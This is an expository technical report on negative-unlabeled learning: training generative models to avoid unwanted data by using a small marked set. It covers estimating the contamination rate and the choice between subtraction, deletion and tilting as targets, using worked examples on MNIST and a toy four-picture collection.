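# Negative-unlabeled learning for generative models: training a generator to avoid unwanted data

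## The problem: training data that contains what the generator should avoid

Negative-unlabeled learning trains a generative model (a program that produces new images, text or other data resembling its training examples) when some of those examples are of a kind it should not produce. The trainer has a large unsorted collection and a small set of known unwanted examples. The aim is a generator that produces every kind of data in the collection except the unwanted kind.

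For example, MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, of which 5,851 show an 8. Suppose 8 is the unwanted digit, and someone marks 586 of the 8s and sets them aside. The other 5,265 stay unmarked among the remaining 59,414 images. An ordinary generator trained on those 59,414 images will produce an 8 about 9% of the time, because that is how often 8s appear in them. The task is to use the 586 marked images to train a generator that produces the other nine digits but no 8s.

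Bergamin, Carraro and colleagues (2022) defined and named this setting in *Novel Applications for VAE-based Anomaly Detection Systems*. The user has a set of unlabeled examples, some of which they would rather not see again, such as explicit songs or scary faces, and a second set of examples marked as unwanted. The problem is hard because the two sets overlap in the space of possible inputs. Bergamin and colleagues call the region where unlabeled and unwanted examples occur together the negative concept, with distribution $p(x|-)$, and the region that holds only unlabeled examples the positive concept, with distribution $p(x|+)$. The goal is to learn $p(x|+)$ and sample from it, but no example is labeled as belonging to the positive concept, and the setting provides no way to check whether a new output is acceptable.

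In their notation, every marked example gets the label $y=0$ and every unlabeled one gets $y=1$, so 5,265 of the images with $y=1$ are 8s. The label records whether somebody has marked the image and is only weak evidence of what the image shows. The contamination rate, $\beta$, is the share of unwanted examples in the unlabeled data, here about 0.089.

This definition is slightly loose. Bergamin and colleagues define the concepts by region, but in the experiments they assign images to them by digit. The two agree for most images but can differ for ambiguous ones. By the regional definition, a 3 that could pass for an 8 lies in the negative concept. The same is true in one of the paper's toy datasets, which consists of two interleaving half-moons of points that overlap slightly, the upper one unwanted. A point in the overlap lies in the negative concept whichever moon it came from.

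### What an ordinary generator learns

A probability distribution over images assigns a probability to every possible grid of pixels, high for grids that look like the training data and close to zero for static. Fitting a distribution means adjusting a model's parameters until its distribution matches that of the training set, often by making the training examples as probable as possible. Sampling means drawing a new item at random, with more probable items drawn more often. *Game of GANs* (2021), a survey, describes the purpose of a generative model as producing synthetic data whose distribution captures that of the real data.

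That purpose makes no distinction between wanted and unwanted data. In *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model as a baseline on images of 25,000 even digits and 2,500 odd ones. Even digits made up 90.9% of the training images and, according to a classifier, 90.4% of the model's outputs.

Four families of model matter here. They fit distributions in different ways, and so they offer different places to push back against unwanted data.

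**Variational autoencoders.** Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assumed that each item $x$ arises from a short hidden code $z$. A network called the decoder turns a code into a distribution over items, $p_\theta(x|z)$. To sample, one draws a code from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve, and decodes it. Training is harder, because the probability of an item is an integral over all codes and nobody can compute it exactly. Kingma and Welling therefore added an encoder, $q_\phi(z|x)$, which proposes codes likely to have produced $x$, and maximized a quantity that can never exceed the true log-probability:

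$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is large when the decoder can rebuild $x$ from its code. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which keeps the codes close to the prior used later for sampling. Raising the bound for every image in the collection raises it for the unmarked 8s too. Bergamin and colleagues' model is such an autoencoder, with a penalty for rebuilding the marked examples well.

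**Adversarial networks.** In the design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an item, and a second network, the discriminator $D$, outputs the probability that an item came from the training data and not from $G$. The two play a game with opposite aims:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

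The best discriminator against a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$ is $D(x)=p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the generator's only optimum is $p_g=p_{\text{data}}$. This is a problem when $p_{\text{data}}$ includes 8s that the generator should avoid. A generator that stopped producing 8s would do worse against the discriminator, which could then classify every 8 as real with certainty.

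**Diffusion models.** These learn to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took a training image $x_0$ and mixed in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ over $T=1000$ steps. The image at step $t$ is $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so that the picture fades into static. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy image and the step number and has to predict the noise. The loss is its squared error, averaged over images, steps and noise:

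$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2\Big]$$

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure static and repeatedly removing a little of the noise it predicts, adding some fresh randomness at every step but the last. Ho and colleagues derived the training loss from an evidence lower bound, then dropped the bound's weighting of the steps because this produced better images. The link to the bound still matters for avoiding unwanted data because a low loss on an image roughly corresponds to a high probability of generating images like it.

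A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token given those before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product $\prod_i p(x_i|x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. Training raises this product for passages in the training data, and the trained model generates text by sampling one token at a time. A model can learn from even small amounts of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents with occasional scraps of French, learned basic French from those scraps.

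### Unwanted rate and coverage

The natural measure of success is the unwanted rate, the share of a generator's outputs that are unwanted. Researchers usually estimate it with a classifier because there are too many outputs to inspect by eye. Bergamin and colleagues trained theirs on fully labeled digits. Takahashi and colleagues instead report the share of outputs that are not unwanted, which they call the non-sensitive rate. Their digit classifier classified 98.46% of test images correctly, so differences of about a percentage point call for some caution.

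A more serious weakness of the unwanted rate is that it doesn't measure variety. A generator that always outputs the same clean 3 has an unwanted rate of zero, but it is useless. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that an adversarial generator can map many different noise inputs to the same output. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", and it is now usually called mode collapse.

What the repeated 3 lacks is coverage: how much of the wanted data the generator can still produce. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed a metric of that name. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024), which applies the metric to variational autoencoders, writes it out as follows for $N$ real examples $x_i$ and generated samples $\hat x_j$:

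$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } \hat x_j \text{ lies within } r_k(x_i) \text{ of } x_i\big]$$

Here $r_k(x_i)$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its $k$-th nearest real neighbor. Each real example has a ball of this radius around it, and coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample. The repeated 3 falls only in the balls of very similar 3s. For our purpose, the real examples must all be wanted, which is easy to arrange on a labeled benchmark and hard elsewhere.

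An ordinary generator that fits the unlabeled data perfectly is at the opposite corner, with full coverage and an unwanted rate of $\beta$. Lowering that rate reduces coverage wherever wanted and unwanted items look alike, so a method that penalizes 8s more strongly will eventually start to lose the closed-up 3s.

Most image experiments also report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, a network trained to recognize objects, and recorded the activity of a late layer. Each group of images then has a mean vector and a covariance matrix, $(m_w, C_w)$ for the real group and $(m, C)$ for the generated one. The distance between the groups is

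$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. FID penalizes the repeated 3 because identical images have zero covariance, so the second term becomes $\mathrm{Tr}(C_w)$, the total variance of the real images, however good the one image is. Contamination also raises FID. When Heusel and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of a set of celebrity faces with miscellaneous pictures, FID rose each time.

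But FID combines several faults in one number. It rises when unwanted images appear, when wanted ones are missing, and when images are blurry. It also depends on which real images are used for comparison. If they came from the unlabeled collection, a perfect score would require the generator to reproduce the 8s in their original proportion. Takahashi and colleagues avoided this by comparing with test images from the wanted classes only.

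### Why not label and delete?

One solution is to find every unwanted example, delete it and train on the rest. This would be easy on MNIST, where every image already has a label, but it is harder on datasets collected from the web. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Researchers later deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images from the dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. If illegal images can remain in such a prominent dataset, images that are only unpleasant can too.

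Automatic classifiers reduce the labor, but different classifiers flag different images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found that one safety classifier flagged 1.2% of 7.94 million images. Discarding every image flagged by any of four classifiers removed 14.7% of the pool. A developer who filters this thoroughly is presumably discarding mostly harmless images.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how well deletion works. They trained the same text-to-image model on versions of the corpus with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to provoke unsafe output. With 9.6% unsafe training images, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe; with 1.2%, the figure was 20.6%, and with none, it was 16.6%. The strict four-classifier filter reduced it only to 13.6%. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model stayed near 1%, so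 these rates reflect deliberate misuse rather than everyday use. Deletion did not measurably reduce image quality, but most of the unsafe output remained. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model can combine individually harmless elements into an unsafe picture. They varied only the training data, so their experiment doesn't show whether training against marked examples would work better.

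Text poses a further difficulty because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise useful documents. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. Their largest model trained on token-filtered data was no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. They also found that a mediocre classifier can suffice if one lowers its threshold, at the price of more false alarms, and trains for long enough. This is strong evidence for filtering, and any negative-unlabeled method for text has to compete with filtering. It is harder to say how well commercial filtering works. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for openly released language models, notes that several leading developers mention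 the practice but none gives precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

Takahashi and colleagues argue for using a few marked examples instead. Labeling everything is impractical, while a small unwanted set is easy to collect, and it is enough because unwanted data is less diverse than wanted data. This difference in diversity is plain when the unwanted data is the digit 8, but less obvious for "unsafe images", a label that covers nine categories in Friedrich and colleagues' scheme, including hate and cruelty to animals.

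### "Negative" and "positive"

Two of the central papers on this subject use "positive" and "negative" in opposite senses. Bergamin and colleagues call unwanted data negative and label it 0, while Takahashi and colleagues call it positive, label it 1, and call the wanted data negative. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) also treats samples of the undesired condition as positives, although "negative" in its title refers to moving away from that condition.

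The reversal comes from positive-unlabeled learning, an older problem in which one trains a two-class classifier from labeled examples of one class and unlabeled examples of both. By convention, the labeled class is called positive, so if only unwanted data is labeled, the unwanted data is the positive class. *Generating Relevant Counter-Examples from a Positive Unlabeled Dataset for Image Classification* (2019) follows this convention and trains an adversarial generator to produce whatever is "unlabeled AND NOT positive". This is the digit task with the class names swapped, although the generator's purpose is to supply counter-examples for an image classifier.

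Other work uses "negative" in senses unrelated to whether the data is wanted. In *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021), the negatives are altered copies of good training images, and in the word-embedding method Word2Vec, a negative is a word from a different context.

This report uses "unwanted" for data the generator must not produce, because papers variously call it negative, sensitive, contaminating or positive. Wanted data is everything else in the unlabeled collection, and none of it is labeled as wanted.

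## The target distribution: what is left when unwanted data is subtracted

A generator that is to avoid unwanted data needs some other distribution to aim for, and the usual choice follows from a little arithmetic. Takahashi and colleagues model the unlabeled data as a mixture. Each item comes from the unwanted distribution with probability $\beta$, the contamination rate, and otherwise from the wanted distribution:

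$$p_U(x)=\beta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)+(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)$$

The unlabeled collection is a sample from $p_U$, and the marked examples are a sample from $p_{\text{unwanted}}$. The trainer has no examples of $p_{\text{wanted}}$, but can solve for it:

$$p_{\text{wanted}}(x)=\frac{p_U(x)-\beta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}{1-\beta}$$

In words: subtract the unwanted data in the right proportion, then rescale what is left so that it sums to one.

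Suppose a collection takes 80% of its pictures from ordinary websites and 20% from a gore site, and only four pictures exist: a landscape (A), a portrait (B), a close-up of a wound (C) and a scene of torture (D). The ordinary sites sometimes carry C because first-aid manuals use it. The gore site carries C and D equally often.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_{\text{wanted}}$ (ordinary sites) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
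| $p_{\text{unwanted}}$ (gore site) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $p_U$ at $\beta=0.2$ | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The trainer can measure only the lower two rows. With $\beta=0.2$, the subtraction gives C a probability of $(0.18-0.2\times0.5)/0.8=0.1$ and D a probability of $(0.10-0.10)/0.8=0$. It gives A $0.40/0.8=0.5$ and B $0.32/0.8=0.4$, so it recovers the top row exactly.

It does so only with the right $\beta$. If the trainer assumes $\beta=0.1$, the result is $(0.444, 0.356, 0.144, 0.056)$, and 5.6% of the generator's outputs will be torture scenes. If the trainer assumes $\beta=0.3$, the result is $(0.571, 0.457, 0.043, -0.071)$. No generator can produce a picture with negative probability, so the trainer can tell that this estimate is too high. An estimate that is too low is harder to notice because it yields a valid distribution with some unwanted data left in it.

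With real data, negative values turn up even when $\beta$ is right. With 10,000 unlabeled pictures and 500 marked ones, the trainer counts about 1,000 Ds in the collection and subtracts 2,000 times the share of Ds among the marked pictures, also about 1,000. The true difference is zero, but both numbers vary by chance, so the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 54 pictures and is negative about half the time. Particle physicists, who routinely subtract background events from their data, have the same problem. Butter, Plehn and Winterhalder (2019), in *How to GAN Event Subtraction*, point out that removing $N$ background events from a sample of $N+n$ leaves an uncertainty of about $\sqrt{2N}$, which can be far larger than the $\sqrt{n}$ expected for the $n$ events of interest.

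The subtraction also assumes that the marked examples are a fair sample of the unwanted data. Suppose the person marking pictures marks only torture scenes, because those are obvious. Then $p_{\text{unwanted}}$ appears to be $(0,0,0,1)$, and the largest share we can subtract is 0.1. The result is $(0.444, 0.356, 0.2, 0)$, which excludes the torture scenes but still includes every wound picture from the gore site.

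### When the data determine β

More data will not help the trainer choose between $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, because a mixture of 90% $(0.444, 0.356, 0.144, 0.056)$ and 10% pictures from the gore site also gives exactly $p_U$. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general formula. If one share of unwanted data fits, every smaller share fits too, because part of the unwanted data can always be counted as wanted.

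The data do set an upper limit. The wanted distribution cannot be negative anywhere, so $\beta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)$ can never exceed $p_U(x)$. The largest feasible contamination rate is therefore

$$\beta_{\max}=\min_{x:\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)>0}\frac{p_U(x)}{p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}$$

In the example, the ratio is $0.18/0.5=0.36$ at C and $0.10/0.5=0.2$ at D, so $\beta_{\max}=0.2$. This equals the true rate because ordinary sites never carry D. Every D in the collection came from the gore site, so we can work out the gore site's contribution from the number of Ds. (With infinitely many possible items, the minimum becomes an infimum.)

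The condition behind this is that the wanted distribution is irreducible with respect to the unwanted one, meaning that it is not itself a mixture containing some of the unwanted distribution. This holds if some unwanted items are never wanted, but it only requires the ratio of wanted to unwanted probability to come arbitrarily close to zero. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the unwanted curve is at least as wide as the wanted one. Both curves are positive everywhere, but far out in one tail the wanted curve becomes negligible next to the unwanted one.

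What if irreducibility fails? Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, derive the exact error:

$$\beta_{\max}=\beta+(1-\beta)\,\kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest share of the unwanted distribution that one could extract from the wanted one. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the ordinary sites include news archives that publish D, so that $p_{\text{wanted}}$ is $(0.444, 0.356, 0.144, 0.056)$. Then $\kappa=0.056/0.5\approx0.111$, and $\beta_{\max}=0.1+0.9\times0.111=0.2$. A trainer who subtracts at this rate removes D completely, although D makes up 5.6% of the wanted data. Without irreducibility, the largest feasible rate is always too high, so the generator avoids too much. Some users would accept this loss, but a user who wanted the news archives would not.

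Zhu and colleagues describe real cases where irreducibility fails. Natural background radiation covers the whole range of gamma-ray energies that a cesium-137 sample emits, and more, so no energy is unique to cesium. In marketing, no customer profile makes a purchase certain. For a category like "unsafe images", irreducibility would require images that are unsafe in every context from which they could have been collected. That seems plausible for child abuse material but much less so for nudity or blood.

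One piece of outside knowledge can replace the assumption. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\beta=P(\text{unwanted}\mid x)\cdot\frac{p_U(x)}{p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}$$

for any single item $x$ that occurs among the unwanted data. If somebody traces a sample of the wound pictures to their sources and finds that five in nine came from the gore site, then $\beta=\tfrac59\times0.36=0.2$, and D never enters the calculation. Zhu and colleagues show that a mere upper bound on the probability can also help. In the news-archive case, half of the Ds are unwanted. Suppose an expert knows only that the share is at most 70%. The trainer then discards a random 30% of the Ds in the collection, and an estimate that also corrects for the discarded pictures falls from 0.2 to 0.14. This is still above the true 0.1, but a valid bound never makes the estimate worse.

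### Estimating β

Statisticians call the general problem mixture proportion estimation, and most of their methods estimate $\beta_{\max}$. The most direct method, estimating both densities and taking their smallest ratio, does not work for images because image densities cannot be estimated accurately enough to divide by them.

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, represent each distribution by the average values of a large set of features, defined by a function called a kernel, and subtract these averages instead of densities. For each candidate rate $b$, they compute the remainder $(p_U-b\,p_{\text{unwanted}})/(1-b)$ in this form and measure its distance from the nearest valid distribution. The distance is zero up to $\beta_{\max}$. Beyond that, the remainder contains negative mass, like the $-0.071$ at D, and the distance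 begins to grow. The algorithm uses binary search to look for the rate where this growth begins, solving a small quadratic program at each step. On six standard datasets, with samples of 400 to 3,200 items, the method did as well as or better than three other methods on every dataset except one about mushrooms.

*Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016; cited in some later papers as "Christoffel et al.") estimates $\beta$ as the $\theta$ for which $\theta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}$ fits $p_U$ most closely. The paper proves that, for a broad class of measures of fit, this overestimates $\beta$ whenever wanted and unwanted data overlap. With one common measure, the Pearson divergence, the best fit in the A–D example is $\theta=0.257$, because scaling up the unwanted distribution makes up for some of the missing mass at C, though it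 overshoots at D. To correct this, the paper adds an infinite penalty wherever $\theta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}$ exceeds $p_U$. The penalty rules out every $\theta$ above 0.2, and the best remaining fit is 0.2 itself, which is $\beta_{\max}$ again. The penalized fit therefore also needs items like D.

A more recent approach, Best Bin Estimation, trains a classifier to score how unwanted an item looks. For every threshold on that score, it divides the share of unlabeled items above the threshold by the share of marked unwanted items above it, then takes the smallest ratio as the rate. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method to set the rate for a model that writes radiology reports. If the classifier ranks D above C and C above the rest, a threshold that admits only D gives $0.10/0.5=0.2$, one that admits C as well gives $0.28/1=0.28$,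 and one that admits everything gives 1. The method needs only a good ranking near the top, which is a much weaker requirement than estimating a density. But the fewest items score near the top, so the ratios there are noisy, and the smallest of many noisy ratios tends to be too small.

If irreducibility is the only assumption, any such estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case, according to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021). Guaranteeing a rate requires a stronger assumption, such as a region that holds a fixed share of the unwanted data and no wanted data. Even under that condition, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove only that their estimate converges. To show that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, they also need their kernel to separate the two distributions cleanly.

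Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, replace irreducibility with the assumption that two features of an item are statistically independent within one class. Here that class has to be the wanted data, since the unwanted data is already available in pure form. The trainer tries different rates and looks for one at which the two features are uncorrelated in the remainder. The equation is quadratic and can have two solutions, in which case the trainer uses a second set of features to choose between them. Hirose and colleagues also supply a statistical test of their assumption, whereas irreducibility is generally hard to check. But their assumption is demanding here, because wanted data is "everything else", and in a varied collection almost any two features depend on each other through the subject.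 For example, the left and right halves of a digit both depend on which digit it is. A weaker version requires independence only given some further features, and for digits those features would have to identify the digit.

A rate estimated on one collection may not hold for the next. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) covers the case where the rate differs between a collection with marked examples and a new unlabeled one. Its estimator has an explicit formula and a computable error bound.

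All of this effort is to avoid labeling a random sample from the collection, which is rather simple. Checking 500 random pictures gives $\beta$ with a standard error of about 0.018 when the true value is 0.2, and requires no assumption about D. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, go further and use such an audit to correct the training objective itself. Every item in their setup has a rough score for belonging to the wanted data, and a small random subset has true labels. They add up the scores over the whole collection, then correct the total using the average error on the audited items. If the scores of 10,000 items add up to 9,000, and 500 audited items have scores that are too high by 0.1 on average, the corrected total is 8,000 wanted items. They apply the same correction to the sums in a kernel-based distance between distributions,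 which can serve as a loss for training a generator. The corrected sums are right on average however bad the scores are, and their generators recovered the clean distribution from heavily contaminated data.

An audit goes slightly beyond negative-unlabeled learning, because it labels some wanted items. It needs few labels when $\beta$ is around 0.2 but many when unwanted items are rare. If one item in 100,000 is unwanted, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none. An annotator who sees only the picture also cannot know whether a wound close-up came from a first-aid manual or from the gore site. An annotator who rejects all such pictures will report $\beta=0.28$, while one who accepts them all will report 0.1. No estimator can resolve this difference, because the annotators disagree about what the generator should avoid.

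### Three targets

Papers on this subject often write as if removing the unwanted data could mean only one thing. In fact they aim at three different distributions. The easiest way to compare them is through the unwanted posterior, the probability that an item is unwanted given what it looks like:

$$P(\text{unwanted}\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}{p_U(x)}$$

It is 0 for A and B, $0.10/0.18\approx0.556$ for C, and 1 for D.

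The target of **subtraction** is $p_{\text{wanted}}$. One way to reach it is to keep each unlabeled item with probability one minus its unwanted posterior. This keeps all the As and Bs, four in nine of the Cs, and none of the Ds. Butter, Huetsch and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis-ready Generative Unfolding*, do nearly this with particle collisions. They train a classifier to estimate $(p_{\text{data}}-p_{\text{background}})/p_{\text{data}}$ and weight each recorded event by the result. Alternatively, they train a generator on the data with weight 1 and on simulated background with weight −1. Both methods need a reliable estimate of the background, including how much of it there is.

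**Deletion** removes every item that could be unwanted, which leaves $(0.556, 0.444, 0, 0)$. Bergamin and colleagues define the positive concept as the region that holds only unlabeled examples. This amounts to deletion because marked examples occur at both C and D.

**Tilting** lets the user choose how harshly to treat doubtful items. Takagi and Sugiyama define the target as

$$p_{\lambda}(x)\;\propto\;p_U(x)\,\big(1-P(\text{unwanted}\mid x)\big)^{\lambda}$$

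where $\lambda\ge0$ is the avoidance strength, and they construct a sampler for a trained diffusion model that approaches this density. At $\lambda=1$ the right-hand side is $p_U(x)-\beta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)$, so tilting and subtraction agree. At $\lambda=2$ the weight of C becomes $0.18\times0.444^2\approx0.036$, and rescaling gives the third row below.

| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
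| Unlabeled data ($\lambda=0$) | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| Subtraction ($\lambda=1$) | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Tilting with $\lambda=2$ | 0.529 | 0.424 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Deletion ($\lambda\to\infty$) | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |

For whole numbers, $\lambda$ has a simple reading. Imagine an inspector who rejects each item at random with probability equal to its unwanted posterior. Then $\lambda$ is the number of such inspections that an item must survive. D fails the first one for certain, so it disappears at every positive $\lambda$, and from there on $\lambda$ matters only for items in doubt. There is also a reading as a price. The tilted density is the distribution $q$ that minimizes

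$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_U)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log\big(1-P(\text{unwanted}\mid x)\big)\big]$$

so $\lambda$ says how much departure from the unlabeled data the user will accept in exchange for less doubtful output.

As $\lambda$ grows, the target concentrates on the items with the lowest unwanted posterior. If no item has a posterior of exactly zero, these may be a tiny part of the wanted data. Takagi and Sugiyama write that the target concentrates on the support of the wanted data, meaning the items that the wanted distribution can produce. This is not quite right, because C belongs to that support and still vanishes in the limit. The effect begins well before the limit. Suppose a classifier puts the posterior at 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, when both should be zero. At $\lambda=1$, this error barely matters. At $\lambda=16$, the value that Takagi and Sugiyama use to steer an image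 generator away from Van Gogh's style, it almost doubles the frequency of A relative to B.

But a larger $\lambda$ gives some protection against an underestimated contamination rate. With $\beta=0.1$ instead of 0.2, the computed posterior at D is only 0.5. Subtraction then leaves 5.6% of the mass on D, and $\lambda=2$ leaves 3.0%. $\lambda=16$ leaves practically none, but it also removes most of the wanted Cs.

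These targets can differ greatly, as the assumptions of Takagi and Sugiyama's convergence theorem show. The theorem requires the unwanted posterior to be bounded away from both 0 and 1 for every item. Every item could therefore be unwanted, so strict deletion would leave nothing to generate. Because no item is certainly unwanted, irreducibility also fails, and $\beta_{\max}$ overstates $\beta$. Takagi and Sugiyama therefore assume that the rate is known or can be estimated from domain knowledge.

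### What "avoid" means for an ambiguous item

If the gore site and the ordinary sites had no pictures in common, the unwanted posterior would be 0 or 1 everywhere and all three targets would coincide. Tian, Su and Yu (2023), in *Leveraging Contaminated Datasets to Learn Clean-Data Distribution with Purified Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove one of their two convergence theorems under this assumption. The other theorem allows overlap and has subtraction as its target, but it requires the contamination rate. The choice between targets therefore depends only on how to handle C, the wound picture, which is fine in a first-aid manual and unwanted on a gore site.

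Some users want deletion because they object to an image whatever its source. A company that runs a drawing app for children would exclude pictures of wounds even if they came from first-aid manuals, and a legal ban on an image applies wherever the image came from. Deletion also removes some wanted data, here the 10% that consists of C. In practice it needs a cutoff, because an estimated posterior is hardly ever exactly zero. Takagi and Sugiyama use a cutoff of this kind when they evaluate the Van Gogh experiment. As a stand-in for the ideal output, they take the 2,048 images least like Van Gogh out of 8,192 unguided ones. They therefore compare a sampler that targets a tilted density with a reference closer to deletion.

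Other users object to the source, and want the generator they would have had if the gore site had never been in the collection. They consider a wound picture harmless at its ordinary frequency, so they need subtraction. Physics provides the clearest examples. Butter, Plehn and Winterhalder simulate collisions that produce an electron and a positron through either a photon or a Z boson, and want to remove the photon part. No one can tell from a single pair which one produced it. In their toy version, the full distribution is $1/x+0.1$ and the background is $1/x$, so subtraction leaves a constant 0.1. Deleting every value of $x$ that the background can produce would leave nothing, since that is all of them. A medical publisher who wants realistic training images is in a similar position, because a generator that never shows a wound would be of little use.

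The unwanted rate can mislead a user who chooses subtraction, because a classifier that detects wound pictures will flag 10% of the output of a generator that matches this target perfectly.

Tilting with $\lambda$ above 1 suits a user for whom C is a matter of degree, such as a stock-photo service that can tolerate an occasional image of a wound but would like fewer of them. At $\lambda=1$ the target is the distribution of the wanted data, which is defined independently of the method. There is no comparable reason to choose 2 or 16, so the user has to try several values and look at the results.

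Research on unlearning, which removes the influence of some data from a model or dataset, offers yet another definition. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) requires the edited distribution $p$ to be far from the unwanted one and close to the wanted one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{unwanted}}\,\|\,p)\ge a,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{wanted}}\,\|\,p)\le\varepsilon$$

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, restate the idea in terms of hypothesis tests and derive the best trade-offs between removal and preservation for a broad class of distributions. For the wound picture, however, the two KL conditions give odd results. The first divergence is infinite whenever $p$ gives D zero probability, so a generator that never produced D but produced C half the time would pass the removal condition for every value of $a$. The second divergence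 is zero for subtraction, about 0.024 for tilting with $\lambda=2$, and infinite for deletion, because deletion rules out a picture that the wanted data contains. Deletion therefore fails the preservation condition for every value of $\varepsilon$, even though it is exactly what the user of the children's drawing app asked for.

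## How the task differs from conditional generation and from positive-unlabeled learning

The training data have two labels, "unlabeled" and "unwanted". A simple approach is to train one generator on both sets and then sample from it using only the "unlabeled" label. This is conditional generation, in which the model takes a label $c$ as an extra input and learns a separate distribution $p(x|c)$ for each label. In a diffusion model, the noise predictor becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$. Conditional generation works well when the labels describe the items. For example, a model trained on correctly labeled digits will produce a 3 when given the label 3.

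"Unlabeled" means only that nobody has marked an item, so it says nothing about the item's content. A conditional model that fits its training data perfectly samples from $p_U$ when conditioned on "unlabeled" and from $p_{\text{unwanted}}$ when conditioned on "unwanted". In the example with the landscape A, the portrait B, the wound C and the torture scene D, conditioning on "unlabeled" still produces D 10% of the time, as often as if there were no labels. The marked examples only add the ability to generate gore on request.

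The model has learned both distributions in the subtraction formula, and only the subtraction is missing. Negative guidance, which steers the sampling steps away from the "unwanted" condition, is one attempt at that subtraction.

Clean labels of wanted data would solve the problem. Suppose somebody supplies 1,000 pictures known to come from the ordinary websites. The model can then have a third label, "wanted", and will return $p_{\text{wanted}}$ when asked for it. These pictures would also reveal the contamination rate. A makes up 50% of them but only 40% of the collection, and it never comes from the gore site, so the ordinary sites must supply 80% of the collection. For any item that is not equally probable under the two distributions,

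$$\beta=\frac{p_{\text{wanted}}(x)-p_U(x)}{p_{\text{wanted}}(x)-p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)}$$

and this holds without irreducibility. A thousand pictures may be too few to train a good generator, but they may be enough to train a classifier that sorts the rest of the collection.

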